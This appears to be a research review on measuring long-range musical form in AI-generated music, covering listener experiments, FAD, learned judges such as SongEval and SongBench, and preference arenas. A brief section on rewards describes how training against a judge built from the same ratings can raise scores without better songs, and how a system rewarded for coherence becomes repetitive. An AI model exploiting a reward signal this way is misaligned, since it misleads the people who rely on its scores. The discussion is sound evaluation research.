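Shuffling all the bars of a piece would leave the first and third measurements unchanged. A piece could have extreme values on all four measurements and still pass, because every genre allows at least four extreme values. A fifth measurement tracks how much the music varies between parts of the piece, but not whether that variation builds toward anything.

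The agent also received notes on the style and short excerpts from real songs before writing. In a separate comparison, 6 of 8 pieces passed with this material and 2 of 8 without it. The pieces are long enough for a theme to develop, but the paper reports no listening test, and none of the checks could distinguish a piece that develops its theme from one that changes at random.

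## Do listeners notice large-scale form?

No program can yet measure whether a piece develops its theme, so researchers usually ask listeners. That works only if listeners notice form. If a song with its sections in a senseless order earned the same ratings as the original, ratings could not measure form, and training a model to raise its ratings would not improve its form. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether listeners notice form by disrupting it in human-composed pieces and checking whether the listeners mind.

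### Ending in the wrong key

Composers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries almost always ended a piece in the key in which it began, and theorists treat that return as the basis of classical form. In *Musical Form and the Listener*, Cook describes playing beginning music students six piano excerpts, lasting from under 30 seconds to about six minutes, each in its original version and in one he had altered to end in another key. The change had a significant effect only in the shortest excerpt, ten bars by Brahms. *The Relative Importance of Local and Global Structures in Music Perception* (Tillmann and Bigand, 2004), a review of such experiments, reports that the effect appeared in the ratings for coherence and completion but not in those for pleasure or expressiveness. With a longer Brahms piece, slightly more students preferred the version whose last section Cook had moved up a semitone.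 He attributes this to how the join sounded, or to the students' tendency to prefer whichever version they heard second.

A preference test can miss a change that listeners hear but don't mind. In *The Effect of Modulation and Formal Manipulation on Perception of Tonic Closure*, Marvin and Brinkman (1999) therefore asked 36 experienced musicians whether 12 excerpts ended in the key they began in. The musicians were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Theorists and musicologists reached 71%, performers 61% and composers 48%. In a second experiment, the researchers cut Handel keyboard pieces into quarters and reordered the quarters so that each piece ended in a different key from its opening. Accuracy fell to 55%, roughly chance. Some listeners may have had no basis for an answer because they never identified the opening key.

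Farbood (2016), in *Memory of a Tonal Center After Modulation*, measured how long listeners remember a key. Fifty trained listeners moved a slider to show how tense the harmony felt as chord sequences left the opening key for 3 to 21 seconds and then returned to it. The longer the music stayed away, the less their ratings showed that they remembered the first key. A second experiment, with 31 listeners, extended the absence to 45 seconds. Together, the experiments showed that listeners still remembered the opening key after 15 to 20 seconds in a new one, but gave no good evidence of memory beyond 20 seconds.

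An eight-bar bridge at 120 beats a minute lasts 16 seconds, so listeners could probably hear the return to the home key after it. In Mozart's K. 310, 57 bars separate the start of the second theme from the return of the first, which is nearly two minutes at the same tempo. A generated sonata that brought its first theme back in the wrong key might therefore score only slightly lower in a listening test.

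### Putting the sections in the wrong order

In 1992, Karno and Konečni reordered the sections of the first movement of Mozart's Symphony in G minor, K. 550. According to Tillmann and Bigand's review, neither music students nor people without training rated the original significantly higher for interest, pleasingness, overall structure or their wish to own a recording. But the averages leaned towards the original, so there may be a small effect that the test was too weak to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference, a test needs about 780 independent comparisons if listeners prefer the original 55% of the time, about 190 if they prefer it 60% of the time, and about 30 if they prefer it 75% of the time. The comparison between Aria and human composers had 41.

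Tillmann and Bigand (1996) disrupted the form more severely in *Does Formal Musical Structure Affect Perception of Musical Expressiveness*. They cut pieces by Bach, Mozart and Schoenberg, each about three minutes long, into chunks of around six seconds. Forty people without musical training rated the pieces on 29 scales. Half heard the chunks in the original order and half heard them in reverse order. Reversing the order had a small effect for the Schoenberg, but it did not change how expressive or coherent listeners found the Bach and the Mozart.

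Lalitte and Bigand (2006), in *Music in the Moment*, report that when the researchers in that experiment explained the manipulation afterwards, almost all the listeners who had heard the original order said so, while those who had heard the reversed order were right only 43% of the time. Lalitte and Bigand take the 43% as a sign that people were unaware of the reversal. But many listeners in the reversed group suspected something, and almost nobody in the other group did, so the reversal seems to have left an impression that the 29 scales didn't capture.

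In their own experiment, the same people heard both the original and scrambled versions. Twenty musicians and 20 people without training listened to the first three minutes of six pieces, three popular and three contemporary. To make the scrambled versions, they shuffled 28 or 29 chunks of about six seconds into an order that avoided obvious jolts. They told listeners that one of two sound engineers, an expert or a novice, had assembled each version. Listeners pressed a key whenever they heard a bad join, then guessed which engineer had assembled the version.

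| Listeners and music | Blamed the novice: original order | Blamed the novice: scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, popular | 17% | 47% |
| Musicians, popular | 32% | 73% |
| Untrained, contemporary | 52% | 75% |
| Musicians, contemporary | 22% | 48% |

Scrambling made listeners in every group more suspicious, but they caught only 17% of the false joins in popular music and 13% in contemporary music. Even these figures overstate how well they detected the joins, because they also pressed the key during intact versions. In popular pieces, they pressed it about 4.8 times per scrambled version and twice per intact one, so only about three presses per piece reflect the scrambling. Scrambling also reduced enjoyment of the popular pieces only slightly. Ratings out of 20 fell from 14.2 to 13.3 among untrained listeners and from 13.2 to 11.6 among musicians, and for contemporary music they didn't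 fall significantly. Many of the joins that listeners caught involved a sudden change of loudness, timbre or tempo, but others were more abstract, such as a development that arrived too early.

Puzzle experiments show in more detail which aspects of form listeners can use. In *Musically puzzling I*, Granot and Jacoby (2011) gave people with varying amounts of training ten shuffled sections of a Mozart sonata movement, K. 570, and asked them to arrange them into a logical whole. Because ten sections can go in 3.6 million orders, the researchers looked for patterns in the answers as well as counting exact solutions. Participants tended to put stable sections on either side of the unstable middle, grouped the developmental passages together, and recognised opening and closing gestures. They showed no sensitivity to the overall plan of keys. A second study (Granot and Jacoby, 2012) found much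 the same with new participants and eight sections of a Haydn sonata.

In the same line of work, *Growing oranges on Mozart's apple tree* tested whether themes need to belong together. Listeners heard the first movements of two Mozart sonatas, K. 280 and K. 332, along with hybrids that mixed sections of the two but kept the overall form and key plan. They didn't significantly prefer Mozart's originals, even after repeated hearings, and those with musical training tended to favour the hybrids. A music model that produced sections of the right type in the right order, with no thematic connection between them, might therefore do as well with listeners as one that developed a theme.

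### Listeners miss what nobody asks about

People can overlook even exact repetition. When Cook played students the first movement of a short Beethoven sonata, most of them either failed to notice that the whole first part repeats or thought the repeat was different. All of them noticed it on a second hearing, when he asked them to label the sections A, B, C and so on. He also cites a 1973 experiment in which Alan Smith stopped a recording of a Haydn symphony movement and asked advanced music students which point in the form it had reached. The students did no better than guessing, because Smith had told them only to listen carefully. Once they knew what he would ask, they did well on two further pieces.

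So these students could follow form but normally didn't. A returning chorus in pop is easier to spot than a repeated sonata exposition, since the words return too and the gap is shorter. Still, if a questionnaire first mentions structure after the music has stopped, some listeners will have been paying attention to something else.

### Does musical understanding happen moment to moment?

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson sees nothing to regret in this way of listening. His book *Music in the Moment* (1997) revives an argument by the Victorian writer Edmund Gurney, which Levinson calls concatenationism. London's (1999) review quotes its four claims: that understanding music is centrally a matter of grasping individual bits and the progression from one to the next, that enjoyment comes only from the successive parts, that form is centrally a matter of how convincingly each part follows the last,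 and that a piece's value rests on the quality of its parts and of those successions. Levinson accepts that large-scale form exists and that noticing it can bring pleasure, but he considers this pleasure weaker than the pleasure of the moment and dependent on it.

Levinson's two main arguments are that knowing a piece's plan does little to change how it sounds, and that awareness of form is only awareness of how events are arranged, abstracted from the events themselves. Tillmann and Bigand conclude that the experiments fit his view well.

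London objects that Levinson's account cannot explain endings. Levinson holds that a returning phrase satisfies listeners because it is familiar, and that they need not connect it to the opening. London replies that listeners hear the return as fitting only if they sense how it helps close the piece, and that anyone with a basic understanding of a piece can tell whether it has ended. London also argues that if listeners who are bored in the moment don't care about form, it doesn't follow that listeners who are absorbed in the moment don't care either.

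The dispute matters less for a missing chorus than for a missing development. A song whose chorus never returns falls short even by Levinson's standard, because a phrase can only sound familiar if the piece has already played it. The two sides disagree about whether a listener also has to grasp the connection to the earlier passage, and therefore about how much a plan of keys spanning two minutes matters.

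Fred Lerdahl and Ray Jackendoff gave the best-known account on the other side in *A Generative Theory of Tonal Music* (1983). They propose that listeners organise a piece's notes into a strict hierarchy, hearing each less important note in relation to a more important one. The evidence supports them over short spans. Tillmann and Bigand describe an experiment in which people had to group together melodies that differed in rhythm and contour but shared an underlying structure. Even untrained listeners did surprisingly well. In another experiment, researchers changed only the first five notes of a long melody, which shifted the key in which people heard the rest. Listeners then judged more than 40% of the notes to be different, though nearly all were the same.

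Over longer spans the hierarchy has less influence. Lerdahl later turned the theory into a formula for musical tension, which predicts that a whole passage in a remote key will sound tense. Farbood reports that Bigand and Parncutt (1999) instead found that tension dropped fairly soon after the new key had settled. Lerdahl and Krumhansl (2007) got a closer fit using some of the same music, possibly because they let listeners decide what "tension" meant. The theory also describes the final understanding of an ideal listener who forgets nothing, so experiments on memory can't refute it, and it can't predict how somebody will rate a song after one hearing.

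### Evidence for longer time scales

Newer experiments suggest that listeners are less forgetful than earlier work implied. Cassano-Coleman, Izen and Piazza, in *Listeners Systematically Integrate Hierarchical Tonal Context, Regardless of Musical Training*, scrambled music at several time scales and tested memory in one group of 108 people and prediction in another. Musicians and non-musicians both did better as more of the original context remained. In a further experiment, described in PsyPost's *You might understand music theory better than you think*, participants heard one-minute pieces and judged whether the researchers had scrambled them every bar, every two bars, every eight bars or not at all. Musicians were better at this, so training seems to help people describe form more than hear it. Both groups had trouble recognising when a piece was intact. Because the pieces lasted only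 a minute, the experiment is weak evidence about whether listeners notice a theme returning after three minutes.

Farbood, Heeger and colleagues (2015), in *The neural processing of hierarchical structure in music and speech*, scanned the brains of experienced pianists while they heard 4 minutes 15 seconds of a Brahms piano concerto, as well as versions with its bars, phrases or seven sections in random order. The researchers measured how closely each pianist's brain activity followed that of the others. Early auditory areas responded consistently to every version. Areas further up the processing hierarchy responded most consistently to the intact piece, even compared with the version that shuffled whole sections of about 38 seconds. Farbood and colleagues conclude that those areas process musical structure over minutes.

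The intact version's advantage may be partly due to the pianists being fresher when they heard it. The analysis used only the first of two runs, every pianist heard the intact version first in that run, and responses were more consistent in the first run than in the second. The participants were also experts, with an average of 16 years of piano lessons. And a brain response to lost structure doesn't mean the listener would rate the piece lower.

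Some apparent sensitivity to form doesn't require a long memory. In *Beginning, Middle, End*, laypeople and expert musicians heard 90 sections from 15 classical sonata movements and sorted them into beginnings, middles and ends. They were sensitive to where each section came from even though they heard it outside its movement, so they must have relied on the sound of the section itself. A model can learn that sound from excerpts, much as Jukebox learned to begin and end its songs plausibly but never repeated a chorus.

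### Telling generated songs from human ones

Deezer (2025), the music-streaming company, announced that 97% of people cannot tell fully generated music from human music, based on an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), participants heard three rock samples, two generated and one from a 1970 album by the band Juicy Lucy. If they had to label all three correctly, random guessing would have succeeded one time in eight, so a 3% success rate would mean that the samples misled people. That result would depend heavily on which three samples the survey used.

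*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports a small experiment in which listeners who received no labels identified the source of upbeat music correctly 56.9% of the time, but the source of calm music only 13.7% of the time. Most of them took the generated calm song for the human one. Of those who preferred the generated calm song, 94% believed a person had composed it. Ratings of generated music may therefore reflect a guess about its origin as well as its quality.

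In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues ran a more careful test with full songs of 1.5 to 4 minutes. They paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent artists, and counted answers only from the 308 listeners who passed an attention check. Listeners identified the generated song in a random pair 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. This rose to 66% when the two songs were similar in genre and sound, and to 75% if those songs had lyrics. Listeners with over ten years of practice on an instrument also did better.

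Listeners explained their choices mostly by the voice and the lyrics. The researchers sorted the comments into seven topics, none specifically about form, and found that people who focused on vocal and technical details were more often right. Listeners spent an average of 2.98 minutes on each pair, which contained between three and eight minutes of music, so many must have decided before the last chorus. The songs date from before March 2025, so Suno's current models may be harder to detect, but a test like this could not show whether their form has improved.

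### What a rating of structure measures

Listeners are most likely to notice an abrupt join, a section that fails to contrast with the one before, or a tune that doesn't come back after a short gap. They will mostly miss the lack of a key plan or an undeveloped theme. This may be why listeners didn't rate Chen, Tan and Yang's segment model higher for its extra repetition but did seem to hear its weak connections between sections. Listeners' insensitivity to development also limits what preference training can achieve. Training on ratings can teach a model to avoid bad joins, but a learned judge that imitates ordinary listeners will also give little weight to development.

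Researchers could test whether their listeners notice the order of sections by including a human song and a version of it with the sections shuffled and the joins smoothed. If listeners rated both equally highly, their ratings of the generated songs would not be evidence about the order of sections in those songs. Studies of generated music often include human pieces for comparison, but shuffled ones seem to be rare. Listeners would have the best chance of noticing form if they heard whole songs, compared both versions, and knew beforehand that the questions would be about structure.

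## Do music benchmarks measure long-range coherence?

Listening tests with shuffled songs would be slow and expensive to run for every new model, so developers mostly report automatic scores. Some measure distances between collections of music, some are counts from notated music, and some come from models trained to imitate human ratings. Most of these scores seem to depend very little on the order of a song's sections, although a program could in principle detect form better than a casual listener because it can compare the first minute of a song exactly with the last. For the best-known score, this insensitivity to order follows from how it is calculated.

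### Fréchet Audio Distance, step by step

Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) was for years the default score for generated audio, although Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, designed it to check programs that clean up noisy recordings. The calculation starts with VGGish, a network that learned to classify the sounds in YouTube videos. VGGish turns each one-second window of audio into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and a new window starts every half second. The program then pools the windows from all the clips and fits a Gaussian to them, which reduces the whole collection to a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It does the same for a large reference collection of clean music and compares the two:

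$$\text{FAD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_r\Sigma_g}\right),$$

where *r* stands for the reference music and *g* for the generated music. Lower is better, and identical statistics give 0. If each embedding were a single number with standard deviation σ, the formula would shrink to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$.

To validate FAD, Kilgour and colleagues had people compare distorted versions of five-second clips and choose the one that sounded more like a studio recording. FAD had a correlation of 0.52 with their judgments, compared with 0.39 for the best older measure. The listeners judged sound quality, and the clips were too short to have large-scale form.

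Pooling discards the order of the windows. Suppose a reference collection contains two songs, each arranged as verse, chorus, verse, chorus, and each section yields one window with one number. These numbers have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Version | Song 1 | Song 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 2, 6, 2, 6 | 3.25 | 1.92 | 0.069 |
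| Sections reordered | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 6, 2, 2, 6 | 3.25 | 1.92 | 0.069 |
| Second halves swapped between songs | 1, 4, 2, 6 | 2, 6, 1, 4 | 3.25 | 1.92 | 0.069 |
| Second halves replaced with new material | 1, 4, 0, 5 | 2, 6, 1, 5 | 3.00 | 2.12 | 0.015 |

After the swap, no verse or chorus returns in either song, yet the score is identical. No verse or chorus returns in the last row either, and the score improves because the new sections happen to bring the pool closer to the reference.

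With real audio, reordering the sections would change the score slightly, because some windows straddle a join between sections. A 192-second song has 383 windows. If it has 12 sections of 16 seconds, only 11 windows, about 3%, straddle a join, and reordering leaves the rest unchanged.

FAD can still detect bad form when it changes the sound, because a song that dissolves into noise or gets stuck on one chord produces unusual windows of audio. Calculating the distance separately for each minute of the song would also detect an ending that sounds like an opening, but it would still miss a chorus that returned with a different tune.

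### What newer distances and text-match scores add

Later researchers mostly changed the embedding or the reference music. Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, asked ten people to rate 300 ten-second excerpts and compared the ratings with each excerpt's FAD score. Scores that used VGGish did not correlate well with the ratings, and embeddings from networks that match sound with text did best. FAD also generally falls as the number of clips grows, at a rate that differs between models.

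The reference music can also be a poor standard. Gui and colleagues used GPT-4 to read the captions of MusicCaps, a common reference set, and found that 39% described low acoustic quality. With VGGish and MusicCaps, four of the five worst-scoring excerpts were bagpipe music. Better choices would make FAD a more reliable measure of sound, but the longest window they tested was ten seconds, or five bars at 120 beats a minute.

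Longer windows might not solve this, because many networks average their features over time before they produce an embedding. Marincione, Mancusi and colleagues (2026) show in *PHALAR* that this averaging removes timing information. They tested whether several networks could match part of a recording, such as the drums and bass, to the remaining instruments from the same recording, given eight candidates. On one collection, the widely used CLAP embedding identified the right candidate 12.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Their own network, which keeps the timing, reached 86.8%. MERT, another music network, reached 67.4% once the researchers replaced its averaging step, so its features did contain the timing. The experiment concerns instruments that line up within seconds, but averaging over three minutes would lose the order of verse and chorus in the same way.

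Several metrics related to FAD fix other weaknesses. Kernel distances don't assume that the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution. MAUVE Audio Divergence compares MERT embeddings differently, and Modrzejewski and colleagues report that its ranking of systems agreed with listeners better than FAD's did. A text-match score, such as the CLAP score, measures how close a clip's embedding is to its prompt's. A prompt could ask for a ballad that returns to its opening theme, but an embedding of ten seconds can't contain both the theme and its return. In their survey, Modrzejewski and colleagues found no accepted measure that distinguishes a coherent three-minute form from music that drifts plausibly from moment to moment.

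### Scores computed from notes and sections

Written notes are easier to compare than sound, but the usual distances between collections of scores have similar limits. Spanio and colleagues tested language models on scores written as text. They also had the models compose, and applied two distances to the results. One compares three simple properties of the notes: how often several sound at once, how steady the rhythm is from bar to bar, and how well the pitches fit a scale. The other works like FAD but uses embeddings of the score's text.

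The two distances gave sharply different results. Without example scores in the prompt, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite was the best of four models on the embedding distance and the worst on the note properties. When the prompt included three short examples in A minor, Codestral-22B achieved the study's highest similarity on the note properties, 89 out of 100, but its embedding distance worsened from 0.96 to 1.75. Spanio and colleagues explain that the model wrote a narrow range of well-formed pieces whose averages happened to match the reference. Reordering sections would hardly affect the note properties, since two of them ignore order and the third compares only neighbouring bars.

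*Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (Kader, Sazzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five automatic measures with three trained annotators' ratings of Bengali songs composed by nine language models. Only one measure, which compares each generated score's statistics with those of the original song, correlated significantly with how often the models got the style right (−0.73). The other four, including a repetition rate, did not. The paper did not compare the repetition rate with the annotators' ratings of structure, where it would be more relevant. The annotators agreed only moderately on structure, which limits how well any measure could match their ratings.

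The crudest measure for symbolic music is the share of scores that contain a repeat sign. A repeat sign guarantees that a passage returns exactly, but a model can reach 100% by ending every tune with one, and the measure misses repeats that a composer writes out in full. The structureness indicator measures repetition in more detail, but it favours monotonous tunes.

Agreement scores come closer to measuring form. Researchers use them to compare a program's division of a recording into sections with a human's, but they can also compare a piece with its altered copy. *Evaluating Music Context Preservation* (Vishe, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses two such scores to check whether editing systems preserve a piece's form. A program gives every moment of each version a section label, then checks whether each pair of moments shares a label in the original and in the copy. The pairwise F-measure summarises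 the matches from 0 to 1, and the adjusted Rand index also corrects for agreement by chance.

Vishe and colleagues altered 50 pieces in known ways. The "ideal" columns show the values a program would give if it always found the right sections, assuming three sections of equal length.

| Change to the piece | F-measure, ideal | F-measure, measured | Rand index, ideal | Rand index, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
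| Moved up a fifth | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Played 50% faster | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.25 |
| ABC becomes ABA | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| ABC becomes AAA | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.19 |

The first two changes leave the form intact, yet they scored about the same as replacing the last section with the first. Vishe and colleagues explain that the sectioning program responds to changes in the sound as well as to section boundaries, and consider the scores useful as relative indicators. That seems generous, since by one score a faster tempo damaged the form more than a missing section did. In a listening test with 11 people, the structure scores matched the listeners' choices 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

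Even an ideal program would miss some reorderings. If ABC becomes CBA, the three sections still differ from one another, so every pair of moments matches the original and both scores stay at 1. Agreement scores also need an original piece, which a generated song doesn't have. For systems that receive section labels, the requested plan could take its place, and the scores would then measure whether the system followed it.

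### Judges that learn from musicians

A learned judge needs no formula for form, because it imitates people who have rated whole songs. SongEval, from 2025, is a widely used source of such ratings. Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MuseCritic*, describe it as 2,399 complete songs in Chinese and English, which musically trained annotators rated from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- overall coherence
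- memorability
- naturalness of breathing and phrasing in the vocals
- clarity of song structure
- overall musicality.

Two of these, coherence and clarity, concern form. A song has high coherence if its transitions are smooth, its dynamics consistent and its emotional tone unified. It has high clarity if listeners can recognise its sections and the sections follow one another logically. The definition of coherence covers the faults that listeners notice most easily, such as an abrupt join. Neither definition requires a theme to develop, and a song could have clear, well-joined sections without ever bringing back its opening tune.

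*SongBench* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) argues that SongEval has a ceiling effect. SongEval's judge gave Suno v4.5 and v5 average scores of 4.45 and 4.44 out of 5, and gave two successive MiniMax models 4.21 each. Wu and colleagues argue that most modern songs are already coherent and natural enough to score near the top of the scale, where small improvements no longer show. They assume that the newer models are better, which is likely, but the scores can't establish it.

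SongBench, published in April 2026, was designed to get a wider spread. It kept 11,717 of 20,000 collected songs, averaging three and a half minutes each. Ten raters, chosen from 29 candidates with professional music backgrounds, scored the songs from 1 to 10 on vocals, instruments, melody, structure, arrangement, mixing and musicality. At least three of them rated each song. The structure rating covers the organisation of sections, natural transitions and "compositional logic". A model was then trained to predict the ratings.

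On 352 songs from outside the collection, the judge's structure scores had a rank correlation with the experts' scores of about 0.82 for individual songs and 0.89 for whole systems. The system-level correlation covers few systems. The published correlations fit a ranking of only seven, in which the judge and the experts ordered three of the 21 pairs differently. They also agreed less on how to order pairs of systems for structure than for any other aspect.

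| System | Melody | Structure | Mixing | Musicality | Mean of all seven aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeVo | 5.10 | 5.08 | 5.18 | 4.33 | 5.18 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 6.11 | 6.09 | 6.12 | 5.12 | 6.04 |
| Suno v4.5 | 6.60 | 6.72 | 6.56 | 5.72 | 6.60 |
| Suno v5 | 6.80 | 6.81 | 6.96 | 5.96 | 6.86 |

Suno v5 scored 6.81 for structure, 6.80 for melody and 5.96 for musicality. All the systems scored lowest on musicality, probably because the raters were stricter there, so these scores don't show that Suno handles form better than music as a whole. Between Suno v4.5 and v5, structure rose by 0.09, the smallest gain of the seven aspects, and mixing rose by 0.40, the largest. Form may be improving more slowly than sound, but the judge's structure score for a single song is off by 0.83 on average, so a difference of 0.09 is weak evidence.

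The judge's structure score also adds little information beyond its other scores. For all 11 systems that Wu and colleagues compared, it is within 0.15 of the mean of the seven aspects. Either form improves along with everything else, or the raters' general impression of a song influences all their ratings and the judge learns that impression.

There is no published score for human songs on the same scale. Wu and colleagues included 1,000 professionally produced songs in the collection as references, so their ratings should exist, but the comparison lists only generated music. A structure score of 6.81 might be close to a professional song's score or well below it.

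### Testing the judges

Testing a judge on songs with a single fault can show what it responds to. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose test set included such songs, for instance a memorable song with low coherence. The organisers trained a baseline judge on SongEval and invited teams to beat it at predicting expert ratings on the same five dimensions.

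Each team's score combines several correlations with accuracy at picking out the best songs, and a perfect score is 1. The winner scored 0.66 for coherence and 0.67 for clarity, compared with 0.61 and 0.57 for the baseline. The team that won a separate contest to predict overall musicality scored below the baseline on both. Predicting how much experts like a song therefore seems to be a partly different skill from predicting how clear they find its structure. But the report gives scores only for the full set of test songs. It does not show how the judges scored the deliberately faulty songs, or whether any of the faults involved the order of sections.

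The judging models were least accurate on the best songs. In the musicality contest, the winner identified the top songs with only 38% accuracy, and Ma and colleagues note that the models often scored such songs too low. This matters for commercial systems because their songs mostly have good sound quality, so weak musical development may be one of the main faults left to find.

The MuseCritic experiments incidentally tested how a song's ending affects judges' scores. MuseCritic is a judge that writes a critique of a song before scoring it, and Zhuang and colleagues used it to retrain Muse, a song generator. Some of Muse's songs failed to stop and trailed off into repetitive noise, so the researchers scored both the full songs and versions cut to a maximum length. The table shows the scores SongEval's judge gave to songs from the original Muse.

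| Part of the song scored | Coherence | Clarity of structure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole song | 3.76 | 3.65 |
| First 6 minutes at most | 3.85 | 3.73 |
| First 5 minutes at most | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| First 4 minutes at most | 4.01 | 3.89 |

Each cut raised both scores. The noise deserved a lower score, and the increase after cutting it shows that the judge's score depends on what happens several minutes into a song. But the cuts may also have removed real endings, and any penalty for stopping mid-song was too small to offset the gain from removing the noise. Cutting clean human songs before the last chorus would separate the two effects.

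Judges can also learn biases from their training ratings. *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (2026) tested SongEval's judge on two sets of real recordings, each split equally among ten genres. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, judges trained on SongEval use genre as a shortcut for quality and overrate pop. The study averages the five dimensions, so it doesn't show how much the bias affects the clarity score. If the bias does affect that score, a well-made fugue could score lower than an ordinary verse–chorus song.

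### When the reward is also the measure

After retraining with MuseCritic's scores as the reward, Muse improved by 0.05 to 0.06 on all five SongEval dimensions. MuseCritic was trained on SongEval's ratings, so the reward and the measure both depended on the same annotators. If both scoring models picked up a bias from those annotators, such as a preference for pop, retraining could raise the scores without improving the songs. Audiobox Aesthetics, which was trained on other ratings, also scored the retrained model higher. That is better evidence of a real gain, but Audiobox Aesthetics doesn't rate form. Changing how much of each song was scored had a larger effect than retraining, moving Muse's clarity score by 0.24.

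SongSculpt's SongBench scores have the same problem more directly. Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend scoring such a system with a judge that played no part in its training, and testing the same songs on listeners. They also cite a live accompaniment system that became repetitive but coherent when trained with rewards. A reward for coherence can easily have this effect, because repeating the last few bars is the safest way to fit with them.

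### What do arena voters hear?

Preference arenas replace the judge with the public. Kim, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Music Arena*, describe a website where a visitor types a prompt, hears tracks from two unnamed systems and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". A statistical model, usually Bradley–Terry, turns the votes into a ranking. It gives each system a strength *s* and assumes that

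$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}.$$

The result is a single number per system, which can't show whether voters preferred its singing, its sound or its form.

Voters also don't have to listen for long. Music Arena unlocks the vote after four seconds of each track, which is two bars at 120 beats a minute. Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a stricter arena that counts only the votes of its own vetted evaluators. Its tracks last about three minutes, and an evaluator must hear at least ten seconds of each. Many people surely listen longer than these minimums. In the pilot for another preference collection, *MusicPrefs*, nine paid annotators spent a median of 68 seconds on each pair of clips, or about half a minute per clip including the time to answer, according to *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025).

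When voters stop listening early, form has less effect on the overall vote. Suppose two systems sound equally good, but one has better form and wins 60% of the votes from people who hear a whole song. If only 30% of voters listen that long and the rest split evenly, the better system wins just 53% of all votes. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,200 votes, compared with about 190 if everybody listened to the end.

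Music Arena logs when each voter plays and pauses each track, so researchers could rank the systems again using only votes from people who heard both tracks to the end. If a system rose in that ranking, better large-scale form would be one possible reason. Voters who finish both tracks may differ in taste from other voters, though, so asking a random group of voters to listen to the end would be safer.

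Zhuang and colleagues tested seven models trained to judge music on 733 pairs of tracks from Music Arena. The best four, which include those from SongEval and SongBench, picked the voters' favourite 71% of the time, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Audiobox Aesthetics, which rates only enjoyment, usefulness, and the complexity and quality of the production, reached 68%. This suggests that rating structure as well adds little or nothing when predicting how people vote.

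### A test that a measure of form should pass

A measure of large-scale form should give a song a worse score when its form is damaged. An experimenter could check for most of what such a measure could miss by damaging human songs in three ways: putting a song's sections in a senseless order, swapping sections between two songs in the same key and tempo, and replacing each returning section with new music in the same style.

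The edits leave joins, and a measure might respond to the joins alone, so as a control the experimenter should also cut each song at the same places and reassemble it in its original order. A second control is to change the key or tempo, which should lower the score less than damaging the form does. The agreement scores did not meet this condition. Some reorderings do little harm, such as swapping the first two verses of a song whose lyrics tell no story, so a good measure should respond in proportion to the damage.

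| Measure | Sections reordered | Sections exchanged between songs | Returns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAD | Calculation: changes only at the joins | Calculation: changes only at the joins, if both songs are in the collection | Calculation: can rise or fall |
| Structureness indicator | Calculation: can stay the same | Calculation: falls if repeats disappear | Calculation: falls |
| Agreement with the original's sections | Calculation: falls only if the pattern of repeats changes | Not tried | Tried only in reverse, by adding a return |
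| Average loss of a music model | Tried with segments of up to four seconds: little change | Not tried | Not tried |
| SongEval, SongBench and similar judges | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |

"Not tried" means there seems to be no published attempt as of late 2026. On this evidence, the structureness indicator comes closest to passing, but it would also give a high score to a song that repeated its first idea throughout.

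Human listeners mostly fail the first two parts of the test, so a judge that imitated them perfectly would also fail, yet it would still predict accurately which songs people like. Failing those parts is therefore not a flaw in a judge meant to predict preference. But a high score from such a judge is no evidence about form, so developers who want to claim progress on form need a different measure, or raters who know what to listen for.

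The test would take little work, because SongBench already has a judge that scores structure and 1,000 professional songs in which a program has marked the sections. The test would involve cutting the songs at those marks, rearranging the sections and scoring both versions.

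## What does music show about models' limits on other long tasks?

Music generators work much like other generative models. MusicGen and language models are both Transformers trained to predict the next token. Stable Audio and many video generators both refine noise into a compressed clip. Weak musical form could be one case of a general limit, in which models learn local patterns but struggle with long works built from nested parts. If so, models should also struggle with long stories and videos, large programs, and mathematical proofs, which also have nested parts.

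Theory gives little support for a general limit on long tasks. Transformers have learned small artificial tree languages, including the top level, and next-token prediction is enough in principle if training gets close enough to the best possible loss. The case for such a limit therefore depends on what models produce in practice.

### Generated stories have tidy plots

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with stories that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 wrote from the same premises. Another model supplied the premises by inferring a writing prompt from each published story. The 61,608 stories averaged 4,753 words, short enough to fit easily in these models' context windows. A language model then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time.

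A classifier using only the 257 questions that don't concern style separated human from generated stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2%, a score that gives both groups equal weight. Rewriting clichés and overblown prose in 278 of Gemini's stories lowered the score only from 95.5% to 93.9%, so the difference isn't only in the wording.

| Feature of the story | Generated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
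| Protagonist's choices drive the ending | 69% | 46% |
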